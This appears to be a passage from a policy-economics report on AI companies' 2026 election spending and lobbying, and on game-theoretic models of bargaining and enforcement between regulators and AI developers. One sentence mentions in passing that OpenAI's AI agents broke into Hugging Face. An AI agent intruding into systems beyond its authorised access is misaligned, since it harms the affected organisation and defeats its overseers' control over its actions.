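Leading the Future's record of 41 wins in 48 races is less impressive than it looks, because the network spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election in safe seats. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Leading the Future's model, the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost.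 This was the AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado.

The losses are weak evidence that the money had no effect. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and in 2026 voters were angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran. Many Republicans who received no AI money also lost.

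### How small the spending is

Tullock asked in 1972 why firms spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder concluded that most campaign money comes from individuals who give because they enjoy taking part in politics, not because they expect a return. They also reviewed studies of whether contributions change how legislators vote. In about three-quarters of the estimates, contributions had no significant effect or appeared to work in the wrong direction.

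Nobody has measured the prize in AI policy, so an estimate has to start from an assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to Infobae. This estimate assumes that each company would gain 1% of its valuation from its preferred federal policy, and that the two want opposite policies. Their stakes are then $14 billion and $15 billion, and in Tullock's contest they would spend a combined total of about $7.2 billion.

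Actual spending was about $170 million, a little over 2% of what the model predicts. That includes $157 million for the two networks and Meta's committees, after refunds, and about $15 million that Anthropic and OpenAI spent on federal lobbying from January 2025 to September 2026. For the model to match actual spending, policy would have to be worth only about 0.02% of each company's valuation.

The gap depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If the right policy were worth 0.1% of a valuation, the predicted total would fall to about $720 million. Spending could also be higher than $170 million. It would be about $550 million, or three-quarters of the lower prediction, if all the AI-related lobbying income in Bloomberg Government's count belonged in the contest and that income doubled in 2026. So the puzzle exists for AI only if policy is worth well over 0.1% of these companies' value. Policy probably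 is worth that much, because the government can keep a model off the market.

Nvidia's case requires less guesswork because export controls block specific sales. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the lost sales of advanced chips to China at an estimated $50 billion. Nvidia's lobbying budget was $4.9 million, or about $1 for every $10,000 of lost sales. Even if only a tenth of those sales were profit, the budget would equal about 0.1% of the lost profit.

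### Why the companies may spend so little

The elections do not fit the explanation that AI companies spend little because their opponents are weak. Public First outspent Leading the Future overall and by almost two to one in the Bores race. Leading the Future also launched with around $100 million, months before Public First existed, which would be odd if it expected weak opponents. From April to June 2025, the recording industry's trade association spent $1.9 million lobbying on copyright and related issues, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $1.5 million lobbying on all their issues. Opposition may still be weak in technical disputes, such as how a federal agency words a testing standard. A good test would be a dispute in which safety groups suddenly gain a rich backer, because developers' spending should then jump if weak opposition had kept it low.

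A truce between the two camps is less likely. By late June, AI money had gone into 35 elections, but the two camps had fought each other only in the Bores race (Fortune, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both then largely withdrew from general election races. They might have agreed to stop wasting money, or each might have noticed how unpopular AI had become. The second explanation is more plausible, because the camps had had little time to develop a truce and OpenAI and Anthropic were both increasing their lobbying. A truce will look more likely if one camp returns to contested races in 2028 and the other immediately follows. If both stay away even from races where the other is absent, AI's unpopularity with voters is the better explanation.

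Influence through information could cost very little. A company that persuades officials by explaining how its models work pays for experts' time, which costs no more when the decision is worth more. In Tullock's contest between equals, by contrast, spending would rise in proportion to the prize. The lobbying figures fit the information account fairly well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, which must have greatly raised the company's stake in federal policy. Its lobbying spending rose only from $1.97 million in April to June (Quartz 2026, citing CNBC) to $2.11 million in the following quarter.

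OpenAI's lobbying spending rose faster, by about 28%, in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. That increase is also small compared with the probable rise in what OpenAI had at stake. But companies need time to hire lobbyists, and executives and lawyers may have done much of the negotiating. Weak opposition would also make spending respond little to how much is at stake. To distinguish the effects of weak opposition from those of the companies' information, an assessor could look at decisions in which an independent body, such as CAISI, already had the technical facts. If the companies' influence comes from having information that regulators lack, they should have much less influence over those decisions.

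Threats to spend money can also influence lawmakers, and they cost nothing if no lawmaker defies them. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's July totals show only $75.8 million raised by the network's three super PACs. An affiliated nonprofit that does not disclose its donors may account for some of the difference, and Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed". Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. She opposes the industry, and her account does not identify a lawmaker who backed down.

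Comparing lawmakers who are retiring with those who are running again would test the claim, because only those running again have to fear an advertising campaign. Voters were pushing for stricter rules in 2026, so intimidation would be a good explanation if lawmakers running again were more reluctant to support such rules than similar colleagues who were retiring. The network's defeats should also make its threats less frightening in the next Congress.

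The remaining possibility is that money buys very little. Several people with good reason to know acted as if they believed this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Meta took back $25 million without explaining why. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race, so for him giving meant trouble at work as well as spending money. Donors who expected another dollar to return much more than a dollar would probably have kept giving.

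The companies' record on policy is mixed. They failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg, which relays the Financial Times. But stopping a federal law is much easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If developers mainly want to prevent new federal rules, they may need only a few dozen senators on their side, and a small budget could be enough. Congress fails to pass most bills, so its inaction is poor evidence that the companies' spending worked. Bills that had the votes to pass and lost them after developers intervened would be better evidence.

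Different parts of the spending may have different explanations. The lobbying best fits the explanation based on information, and the retreat from elections best fits the one based on disappointing returns. There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether threats made much difference.

### From spending to decisions

Exame (2026) points out that a payment declared in a lobbying report does not show that anyone changed a decision. A bill's appearance in a company's report also does not show whether the company supported it, opposed it or wanted one clause rewritten.

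The effect of election spending is also hard to measure because donors choose candidates who already agree with them. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman whose stated views on AI are close to the network's. The network also spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Neither Panetta's agreement nor Donalds's disagreement shows what the candidate would have done without the money. To judge that, an assessor needs evidence from before the payment, such as an earlier vote or a draft of the bill, and some reason to rule out other causes of a change, such as pressure from voters.

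## Pricing a concession in a single deal

In a deal, a developer pays only if it gets the decision it wants, whereas in a lobbying contest the losers pay too. An assessor can therefore try to find the lowest price that the policymaker (the regulator or legislator who makes the decision) would accept. The payment can take forms other than a bribe, such as campaign money, public support or, in an example from *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), a lucrative industry job for a regulator who retires.

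### Who sells favours, and where they stop

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries buy regulation much as they buy other things. The seller is a political party, and the industry pays with votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can reward a congressman by hiring his law firm. Competition between parties keeps the price near the cost of running a party, but a party without serious rivals can charge more.

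Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little from any one favour to study it, and because a single vote has to cover every issue. A legislator who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded campaigns to replace them, and the people who gained from each refusal would hardly notice.

Stigler's best evidence concerns the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and farmers wanted high ones. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried freight over longer distances, since trucks competed less on long hauls. These factors and road quality together explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The limits tended to follow economic interests, but Stigler had no data on what anyone paid for them.

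Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, reads Stigler's theory as an auction in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else. He then shows that even a winning industry gets less than it wants, because each further favour brings the regulator less support and more opposition than the one before. The regulator stops when the next favour would lose as much support as it gains.

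Suppose that a regulator can drop the invented testing rule one tenth at a time. Each tenth earns 11 units of support from the developers. The first tenth costs 2 units of support elsewhere, the second costs 4, the third 6 and so on. The regulator drops five tenths and keeps the other half of the rule, because the sixth tenth would cost 12 units. If an accident doubled the opposition to every step, the regulator would drop only two tenths. (These numbers are invented too.)

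Peltzman also expected regulators to favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms, because a regulator who wants support from both groups spreads losses and gains between them. If he is right, fast-growing AI revenues should make regulators more eager to secure a share of the gains for the public.

### The lowest price of a relaxation

Bernheim and Whinston's "menu auction" makes it possible to put a figure on the price. Each interested party offers the policymaker a payment for every possible decision, and pays only the amount it attached to the decision that the policymaker makes. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, applied this idea to trade policy, with politicians who value both the contributions they collect and the welfare of voters. Let *a* be the weight that a policymaker puts on a dollar of public welfare, compared with a dollar of contributions.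 The lowest price of a relaxation is then

*a* × the harm it does + the most that opponents would pay to stop it.

The hypothetical testing rule prevents $300 million of harm a year. A policymaker with an *a* of 0.1 dislikes that harm as much as losing $30 million in contributions. If nobody else makes an offer, the developer can get the rule relaxed for $30 million. If safety groups offer $10 million to keep the rule, the price rises to $40 million. Without opponents, the policymaker relaxes the rule whenever *a* is below 1/3, because the price is then less than the $100 million the developer saves. With the safety groups' offer, *a* must be below 0.3.

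The safety groups lose but keep their $10 million. The policymaker comes out ahead by the amount they offered, since $30 million of the developer's payment only makes up for the harm. Bernheim and Whinston find more generally that the decision-maker gains more when the bidders' interests conflict more. A policymaker who wants contributions therefore has a reason to keep the opposition active.

The developer's stake does not affect the price. If the hypothetical rule cost the developer $1 billion, the relaxation would still cost $40 million. This may be another reason AI companies spend so little compared with what policy is worth to them.

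Free riding also matters less than in a contest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a relaxation priced at $40 million would save each of five developers $15 million. None would buy it alone, but together they could. Bernheim and Whinston show that such groups succeed if every party makes "truthful" offers, which reflect how much better or worse each decision would be for that party. In other possible outcomes, two parties both fail to make a serious offer because each expects the other not to. Bernheim and Whinston set these aside partly because parties that can talk to each other would probably avoid them. Large developers can talk to each other, although competition law limits what they may agree to.

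### Estimates of the weight on public welfare

Nobody has measured *a* for AI policy. The best-known estimates come from trade, where economists infer *a* from which industries get protection against imports. In *Protection for Sale*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) used American trade barriers from 1983 and found a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes *a* about 49. In the 1997 version of the paper, they put *a* between 50 and 88 and called the result surprisingly high.

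These estimates count an industry's profits as part of public welfare, so the harm in the formula is the net loss to society. For the hypothetical relaxation, that loss is $200 million, so the policymaker sells if *a* is below 1/2 instead of 1/3. If *a* were 49, the policymaker would charge $9.8 billion for a relaxation worth $100 million to the developer.

An *a* of 49 means that a politician would turn down $48 in contributions to spare society a loss of $1. It is hard to believe this of people who spend so much of their time raising money. The way economists obtain the estimate helps to explain why it is so high. In Grossman and Helpman's model, an industry with a lobby gets a tariff that makes up this share of the product's domestic price:

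(1 − L)/(a + L) × z/e.

L is the share of the population that belongs to any lobby, z is the industry's output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price. If hardly anyone belongs to a lobby, output equals imports and e is 2, the tariff is about 17% of the price when *a* is 3 and about 1% when *a* is 49. Low barriers therefore lead to a high estimate of *a*. American barriers were low in 1983, when non-tariff measures covered on average 13% of an industry's imports. If they were low for some reason outside the model, such as a president's belief in free trade, the estimate would overstate the government's concern for welfare.

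The estimates also never compare *a* with an actual price. Goldberg and Maggi used data on contributions only to decide which industries had lobbies, because the model makes no simple prediction about how much each lobby pays. A more basic problem is that the usual method can seem to support Grossman and Helpman's model even when protection follows a different rule. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) showed this in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* by simulating trade policy in which protection responds to surges in imports. The method is therefore a weak test of whether politicians sell protection at all.

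Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga analysed Indian data with another method, which does not need information about lobbies or contributions. They found that the government gave contributions a third of the weight it gave welfare, so *a* was about 3. They consider this more plausible than the American figures, but the country differs as well as the method.

Even at an *a* of 3, the policymaker would not suspend the invented testing rule, because the price would be $600 million, more than the developer would save. A compromise is easier to buy. Suppose the lighter voluntary measure, which costs the developer $20 million, prevents $200 million of harm. Replacing the rule with it saves the developer $80 million and leaves society $20 million worse off. The price is then $60 million, which is less than the developer saves, so the policymaker sells. An assessor who finds that a government refuses to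 repeal safety rules outright should still check what it accepts in their place.

A developer can also lower the price by persuading the policymaker that the rule prevents less harm. At an *a* of 49, if the developer convinced the policymaker that the invented rule prevented only $101 million of harm, the policymaker would perceive a net loss of $1 million from suspending it and would do so for $49 million. If the true *a* is near the American estimates, most of what developers gain from policymakers must come from persuasion or from relaxations that do little net harm, and very little from payment.

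### Payment for not starting a fight

In a menu auction, the lobby makes the offers, so it pays only the least that the policymaker will accept. Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, considers this setup unrealistic because it gives lobbies full power over the agenda and leaves out the legislative process. A government that sets its own agenda may be able to charge much more.

*Inside the West Wing* (Langtry, 2024) studies a government that collects contributions in return for leaving an issue alone. Its example is President Obama's 2010 health reform. The administration dropped provisions that would have let Americans re-import cheaper medicines. In return, the drug industry agreed to provide $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage, and its trade association was willing to spend $150 million on advertising for the reform. Leaked emails show that White House officials discussed the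 content and placement of the advertisements with the industry's representatives. In one email, a Democratic strategist reported warning that the money would go elsewhere if the administration went beyond limits the industry had set.

In Langtry's model, the government has a limited stock of political capital, which includes anything that wins legislators' votes, such as jobs, committee seats and visits to their districts. It can deter an industry from fighting by committing as much capital as victory would be worth to the industry. If it gives way instead, it keeps that capital and can demand something in return.

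Suppose that a government has five disputes, each with a different developer. Winning is worth $100 million to each developer and would cause $300 million of harm. The government would need $500 million of political capital to deter all five, but it has only $100 million. It gives way in two disputes and charges $100 million for each, which leaves it with $300 million, just enough to deter the other three developers. If it had started with $300 million, it would have given way only once, at the same price. (All these figures are invented, and Langtry's own model has a very large number of small disputes.)

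A weaker government therefore sells more relaxations, but not at a lower price. The two developers pay the full value of winning because each knows it would otherwise face a government able to beat it. If some relaxations are more harmful than others, the government sells the least harmful first.

A government with enough capital to win all five disputes would not sell a concession in any of them. Giving way in a dispute would cost it $300 million and save $100 million of capital, so it would ask for at least $200 million from a developer that gains only $100 million. It would sell if the harm were less than twice the developer's gain. If the harm were $150 million in each dispute, the government would give way in all five, for a payment of between $50 million and $100 million each.

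Langtry concludes that banning special treatment may not always be wise, because deals that look bad individually can help a government win more important fights. This conclusion depends on his assumption that the government is on the public's side in every dispute. Officials who use what they gain from these deals to get re-elected give the public nothing in return. He also finds that governments may collect more capital than they need if the favours they trade for it are only mildly harmful, which can leave society worse off.

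Lobbying reports would reveal little about such a deal. In the model, the government never loses a fight and industries do no lobbying of their own, though Langtry admits that the complete absence of lobbying comes from a simplification. An assessor should look instead for a proposal that a government drops before any vote, around the time a developer starts to support something else the government wants.

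### Voluntary measures under the threat of a rule

The regulator can also be the buyer. Suppose that the invented testing rule is only a proposal and the regulator would like the developer to adopt the lighter measure now. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed this kind of bargain in 1998 for voluntary environmental agreements. A developer that expects its acceptance to end the threat of a rule will adopt a measure without compensation if

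cost of the measure ≤ probability of the rule × cost of the rule.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost a developer $100 million, and the regulator offers to replace it with a lighter measure that would cost $20 million. If the rule has a 30% chance of passing, its expected cost is $30 million, so the developer accepts the lighter measure and asks for nothing else. If the chance is only 10%, the expected cost is $10 million, and the regulator has to offer another $10 million in relief, perhaps by relaxing a different rule.

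If the other rule also prevents $3 of harm for every dollar it costs, giving the developer $10 million of relief causes the public $30 million of harm.

Even when a measure costs the regulator nothing, the public gives up the chance of getting the full rule. A 30% chance of the rule's net benefit of $200 million a year is worth $60 million a year. The lighter measure costs $20 million, so it must prevent $80 million of harm to be worth as much as waiting. The table repeats this calculation for other probabilities, before counting any harm from the relief. All its figures are invented.

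| Chance of the rule | Expected cost of the rule to the developer | Relief that the developer needs | Harm that the measure must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30 million | None | $80 million |
| 20% | $20 million | None | $60 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| 0% | None | $20 million | $20 million |

If the lighter measure prevents $200 million of harm, it is better than any of these chances of getting the rule, but worse than having the rule for certain. A regulator can therefore be right to accept a voluntary measure instead of a proposed rule that may not be adopted, but wrong to accept it in place of a rule already in force.

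Lobbying against the mandatory rule raises the price the regulator pays for voluntary safety. If the developer's lobbyists cut the chance of the rule from 30% to 10%, the measure goes from being free to costing the regulator $10 million. The developer gains from that lobbying even if it always intended to adopt the measure. Safety groups could save the regulator the $10 million by raising the chance of the rule from 10% to 20%, even if the rule never passed.

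Cutting the chance of the rule from 30% to 20% would gain the developer nothing if the regulator wanted only the $20 million measure. But with a 30% chance of the rule, the regulator could ask for measures costing up to $30 million without offering relief. If it asked for as much as it could get, it would lose $1 million worth of these measures for every percentage point that lobbyists took off the chance.

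A regulator may also weaken its own threat to avoid the burden of being lobbied. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) models an agency that proposes a rule, which the industry then lobbies to weaken. The final rule's strictness equals the agency's preferred strictness minus β/(2α), where β is the burden that lobbying places on the agency and α reflects how costly lobbying is for the industry. On an invented scale, an agency that prefers a strictness of 10, with a β of 4 and an α of 1, ends up with 8. If β reaches 20, the agency proposes 0, which is what the industry wants, so the industry has no need to lobby. Legislators who foresee this can choose an agency stricter than they are. If they want a strictness of 8 in the first case, they need an agency that prefers 10.

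### Keeping the bargain

All these prices assume that both sides keep their word, but in a single round they have little reason to. The developer can stop testing once the legislature has dropped the rule, and the regulator can propose the rule again after the developer has paid for its tests. Menu auction models avoid this problem by assuming that parties pay what they offered, but no court would enforce the sale of a public decision.

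Doubt about the other side's promise changes the price. Suppose the developer believes that adopting the lighter measure would only halve the chance of the rule, from 30% to 15%. It then avoids an expected cost of $15 million by spending $20 million, so it wants $5 million in relief for a measure that it would have accepted free if the threat had ended completely. (These figures are invented as well.)

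Analyzing a single deal also leaves out what each side learns from it. A developer that accepts a measure without compensation shows that it can manage without it, and the regulator may ask for more next time. If a regulator drops a threat for too little in return, developers may take its next one less seriously. How much these later rounds affect the terms each side accepts now depends on how patient the two sides are.

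## When a patient regulator gets safety concessions cheaply

Patience can help a regulator get better terms from a developer in a hurry. It can also give the regulator more reason to punish a developer that later breaks its word.

### Bargaining by alternating offers

Suppose that a developer cannot release a new model until it agrees with the regulator on how to test it. Agreement is worth $100 million, which the two sides can divide. The regulator takes its share as safety measures at the developer's expense, and the developer keeps the rest. The regulator makes the first offer. If the developer turns it down, the developer makes its own offer a year later, and they take turns until one side accepts. (The dollar amounts and levels of patience here are invented.)

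Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that such bargaining has only one outcome if neither side believes threats that the other would not carry out. The side that offers first gets this share of the gain from agreement:

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

Here d₁ is its own patience and d₂ is the other side's.

The formula follows from what each side could get by waiting. The regulator's share is x when it offers first, and the developer's share is y when the developer offers first. If the developer refuses an offer, it gets y a year later, which is worth d₂y to it now. The regulator therefore has to offer it d₂y, so x = 1 − d₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d₁x. Solving the two equations for x gives Rubinstein's share.

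Against a developer with a patience of 0.8, a regulator with a patience of 0.9 gets 71% of the gain, or $71 million of safety measures. A regulator with a patience of 0.6 gets only 38%. Both reach agreement in the first round, so the patient regulator never has to wait. Each regulator gives up the same thing, its consent to the release, but the patient one gets nearly twice as much safety in return.

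Making the first offer also helps. If the developer makes it, the two regulators get 64% and 23%. This advantage disappears when the sides can answer each other quickly. With daily offers and the same yearly patience, the regulators would get about 68% and 30%, whoever made the first offer.

Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round of delay costs each side a fixed sum. The side that offers first gets everything if its cost is lower, but only an amount equal to the other side's cost if its cost is higher. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the regulator offers first and that a round of talks costs it $1 million in staff time and the developer $2 million in lost sales. The regulator gets the whole $100 million. If the costs are reversed, it gets $1 million. An assessor therefore needs to know what kind of loss delay causes, as well as which side is in more of a hurry.

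People bargain somewhat less ruthlessly than this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave participants unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. Participants tended to refuse offers they thought unfair. The 71% and 38% figures are therefore more useful for showing who gains from patience than for forecasting outcomes.

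Regulators and developers also have something new to settle with every AI model. In *Repeated bargaining*, two parties who disagree over one deal lose all the deals that would have come up in the meantime. In the paper's only stationary equilibrium, where the parties behave the same way in every period, they agree every time. If a dispute over one AI model's tests would delay work on the next, open disputes should be rare, and their absence doesn't show that the regulator is lenient.

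### When a developer keeps its promise

Now suppose the developer has promised to carry out the lighter testing measure, which costs it $20 million a year. If the regulator catches it skipping the tests, strict oversight begins the next year and never ends. Strict oversight would cost the developer $30 million a year, so it would be $10 million a year worse off than if it had kept its promise. (All these figures are invented.)

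Let c be what the developer saves by breaking its promise this year, q the chance of detection and L its yearly loss under strict oversight. A developer with a patience of d keeps its promise if

c ≤ qL × d/(1 − d).

The last term is the value today of receiving one unit every year, starting next year. It is 9 when patience is 0.9 and about 2.3 when patience is 0.7.

If skipped tests have an even chance of being detected, a developer with a patience of 0.9 would save $20 million by skipping them but expect to lose $45 million, so it keeps its promise. With a patience of 0.7, it expects to lose only about $12 million, so it skips the tests. The break-even patience is 0.8.

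Better detection can make up for impatience. The developer with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep its promise if the chance of detection were at least 86%, which is one reason for a regulator to want evaluators who run tests themselves. The punishment must also last long enough. If the chance of detection is 50%, the regulator would have to keep up strict oversight for at least six years to deter the developer with a discount factor of 0.9 from breaking its promise.

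A regulator can win more from an impatient developer, but that developer has less reason to keep its promises. If the developer's patience fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the regulator, whose patience is 0.9, would get 87% of the gain from agreement instead of 71%. But the developer would then expect to lose only $7.5 million by skipping $20 million worth of tests. A regulator that wins generous promises from a developer racing to release a model should therefore ask for as much of the testing as possible to be done before it consents.

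A similar condition applies to sharing information. *Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2020) models an informed party that repeatedly advises a decision-maker, as political advocates advise politicians. Their informal understanding lasts only if the decision-maker's gain from breaking it is at most d/(1 − d) times the relationship's value per round, where d is the discount factor and value is measured against the worst each side could suffer if the relationship broke down. The informed party shares more as both become more patient. If the decision-maker reacts strongly to what it learns, the informed party withholds information where their interests conflict most. By this reasoning, a developer might share routine test results freely but stay vague about those most likely to delay a release.

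### When a regulator carries out its threat

Strict oversight costs the regulator something too. It has to hire testers, fight the developer in court and put up with complaints from politicians. Suppose this costs it the equivalent of $30 million in the first year. From then on it is $10 million a year better off than if it had let the broken promise pass and the developer had gone on skipping tests. (These are invented figures for what the officials themselves care about, which may be far less than what the public has at stake.)

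The regulator carries out its threat if $10 million × d/(1 − d) is at least $30 million, where d is now its own patience. This requires a patience of at least 0.75. The regulator at 0.9 therefore acts, since the formula gives $90 million, while the regulator at 0.6 does not, since it gives only $15 million.

A developer that knows its regulator is at 0.6 expects no strict oversight and skips the tests, however patient the developer is. A developer that doesn't know has to estimate how likely strict oversight is. The developer at 0.9 expects to lose $45 million if strict oversight is certain to follow detection, so it keeps its promise only if it puts the chance of that response at 44% or more.

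Users' reactions can give a regulator a reason to be strict. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game between a regulator, an AI developer and a user. If the user trusts AI products whatever the regulator does, the regulator does better in a single round by being strict only when the developer is breaking the rules and the government's reward for catching it exceeds the cost of monitoring and punishment. If the user trusts AI products only under a strict regulator, a lenient regulator loses the benefit it gets from AI adoption, which the paper sets at 4. The regulator then does better by being strict even with a developer that follows the rules when monitoring costs 0.5, but not when it costs 5.

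Buscemi and colleagues had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play all three roles. In single rounds, making trust depend on the regulator's record encouraged trust and safe development among the GPT-4o players, but trust stayed low among the Mistral players. This is weak evidence about human officials, but the payoffs show why a regulator may not enforce rules when monitoring is expensive, even if the public is watching.

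### Tit-for-tat and the firm's record

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, applied this kind of reasoning to pollution control, using an example loosely based on two Californian cases. In one, a firm and its regulator agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz used hypothetical numbers for the remaining outcomes.

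| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons less pollution; costs the firm $2 million | 125 tons less; costs the firm $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons less; costs the firm $1 million | 75 tons less; costs the firm $3 million |

In a single encounter, evasion saves the firm $1 million whatever the regulator does, and strictness gains the regulator 25 tons whatever the firm does. The firm therefore evades and the regulator is strict, which yields 75 tons at a cost to the firm of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

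If the regulator and the firm keep meeting, the regulator can use a strategy called tit-for-tat. It is flexible at first, turns strict when the firm cheats, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. With Scholz's numbers, cooperation lasts if both sides have a patience of at least 0.5. The condition includes the regulator because it is also tempted to cheat, by letting the firm pay for the better production method and then demanding the scrubber as well.

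Tit-for-tat forgives quickly, so it works only if a short punishment is severe enough. In the hypothetical testing example, one year of strict oversight would cost the developer at 0.9 an expected $4.5 million, far less than the $20 million it saves. The regulator would need to impose heavier sanctions or continue them for longer.

Winston Harrington proposed in 1988 that regulators use a firm's record to get more compliance from small fines. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested his idea on 114 students. Students were in either a lenient group, with a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, or a strict group, with a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Students caught violating the rules in the lenient group moved to the strict one. In the most informative version, students found complying in the strict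 group had a 90% chance of moving back. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing for another round, to represent firms that value each round 90% as much as the one before.

Complying cost 200 in that version, more than the expected fine of 150 in the strict group. But it also gave a student in the strict group a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group. Cason and Gangadharan's model implies that this chance was worth about 112, so the net cost of complying was about 88. In the strict group, 63% complied, compared with 11% in the lenient group, where the model predicts that everyone would cheat. When Cason and Gangadharan varied the costs, compliance changed less sharply than predicted, which they attribute to people choosing the better option often but not always.

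Harrington's method works poorly for dangerous violations. A firm that followed the best strategy in this experiment would spend most of its time in the lenient group and comply in only about 31% of rounds. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington assumed identical firms with known costs, and that his results may not hold otherwise. This is a serious problem for AI because a developer usually knows its costs better than the regulator does and may prefer not to reveal that they are low.

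Still, real regulators appear to gain a lot from using plants' compliance records. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency labels the worst and most persistent offenders "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. One Texas oil refinery received this label after a leak in 2011, and its fine for a later, minor release doubled. It got off the list in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) used seven years of data on American plants to simulate enforcement that ignored their records. Pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to prevent that increase. These estimates come from a model of how plants decide to invest, since nobody has tried enforcing the law this way.

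Leniency towards some violations may also be part of a bargain. In *Regulatory dealing*, an agency tolerates violations in some places to get more compliance in others. An assessor who finds an unpunished violation should therefore check whether the developer complied more elsewhere before attributing the leniency to capture.

### Sanctions a regulator can believably use

A huge penalty deters little if the regulator would almost never impose it. Suppose a regulator could withdraw a model from the market at a cost to the developer of $1 billion, but would do so after only 1% of violations. The expected penalty is $10 million. A $50 million fine that it would impose after 60% of violations has an expected cost of $30 million. (These figures are invented.)

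Braithwaite therefore recommends an "enforcement pyramid" in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. He developed the idea further with Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal prosecution to suspending or revoking a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom because firms know the regulator can go higher. Braithwaite proposes a similar pyramid for whole industries, beginning with self-regulation and ending with detailed rules and automatic punishment.

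His reasons go beyond deterrence. He thinks that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that constant punishment destroys their goodwill and teaches them to look for loopholes. In *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) expects this approach to work better if the regulator can reconcile the law with the regulated community's own sense of right and wrong. Developers who think a testing rule is pointless may take a penalty as an insult and resist harder.

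Braithwaite also describes a group of Australian agencies, among 96 that he and his colleagues classified, that had enormous powers and almost never used them. He calls them "Benign Big Guns". The broadcasting regulator, for example, could take a station off the air, but a critic described its method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. A regulator might impose no penalties because everyone obeys it or because the industry has captured it, so an assessor also needs evidence of what the firms did.

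### A reputation for toughness

Punishing one firm can change how others behave. Chester Bowles, who worked in the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would always break it. He thought the remaining 75% would probably comply if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing.

Evidence from paper mills supports him. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 large American mills between 1988 and 1996. Regulators imposed only 24 relevant fines, averaging $48,000. Each additional fine reduced the statewide chance of a violation by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

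The mills reported their own pollution, so a fine could have led them to hide violations. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. But only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any of these fines, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Large companies may also react differently. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), which studied air pollution from 116 mills, found that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

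The effect fades quickly, so a regulator has to keep renewing its reputation, but the benefit also comes soon. Over the two years, the reduction is worth about 0.79 of a year's violations to a regulator with a patience of 0.9 and 0.48 to one with a patience of 0.6. An official with little patience could still find a fine worthwhile if it is easy to impose, though perhaps not a long court case.

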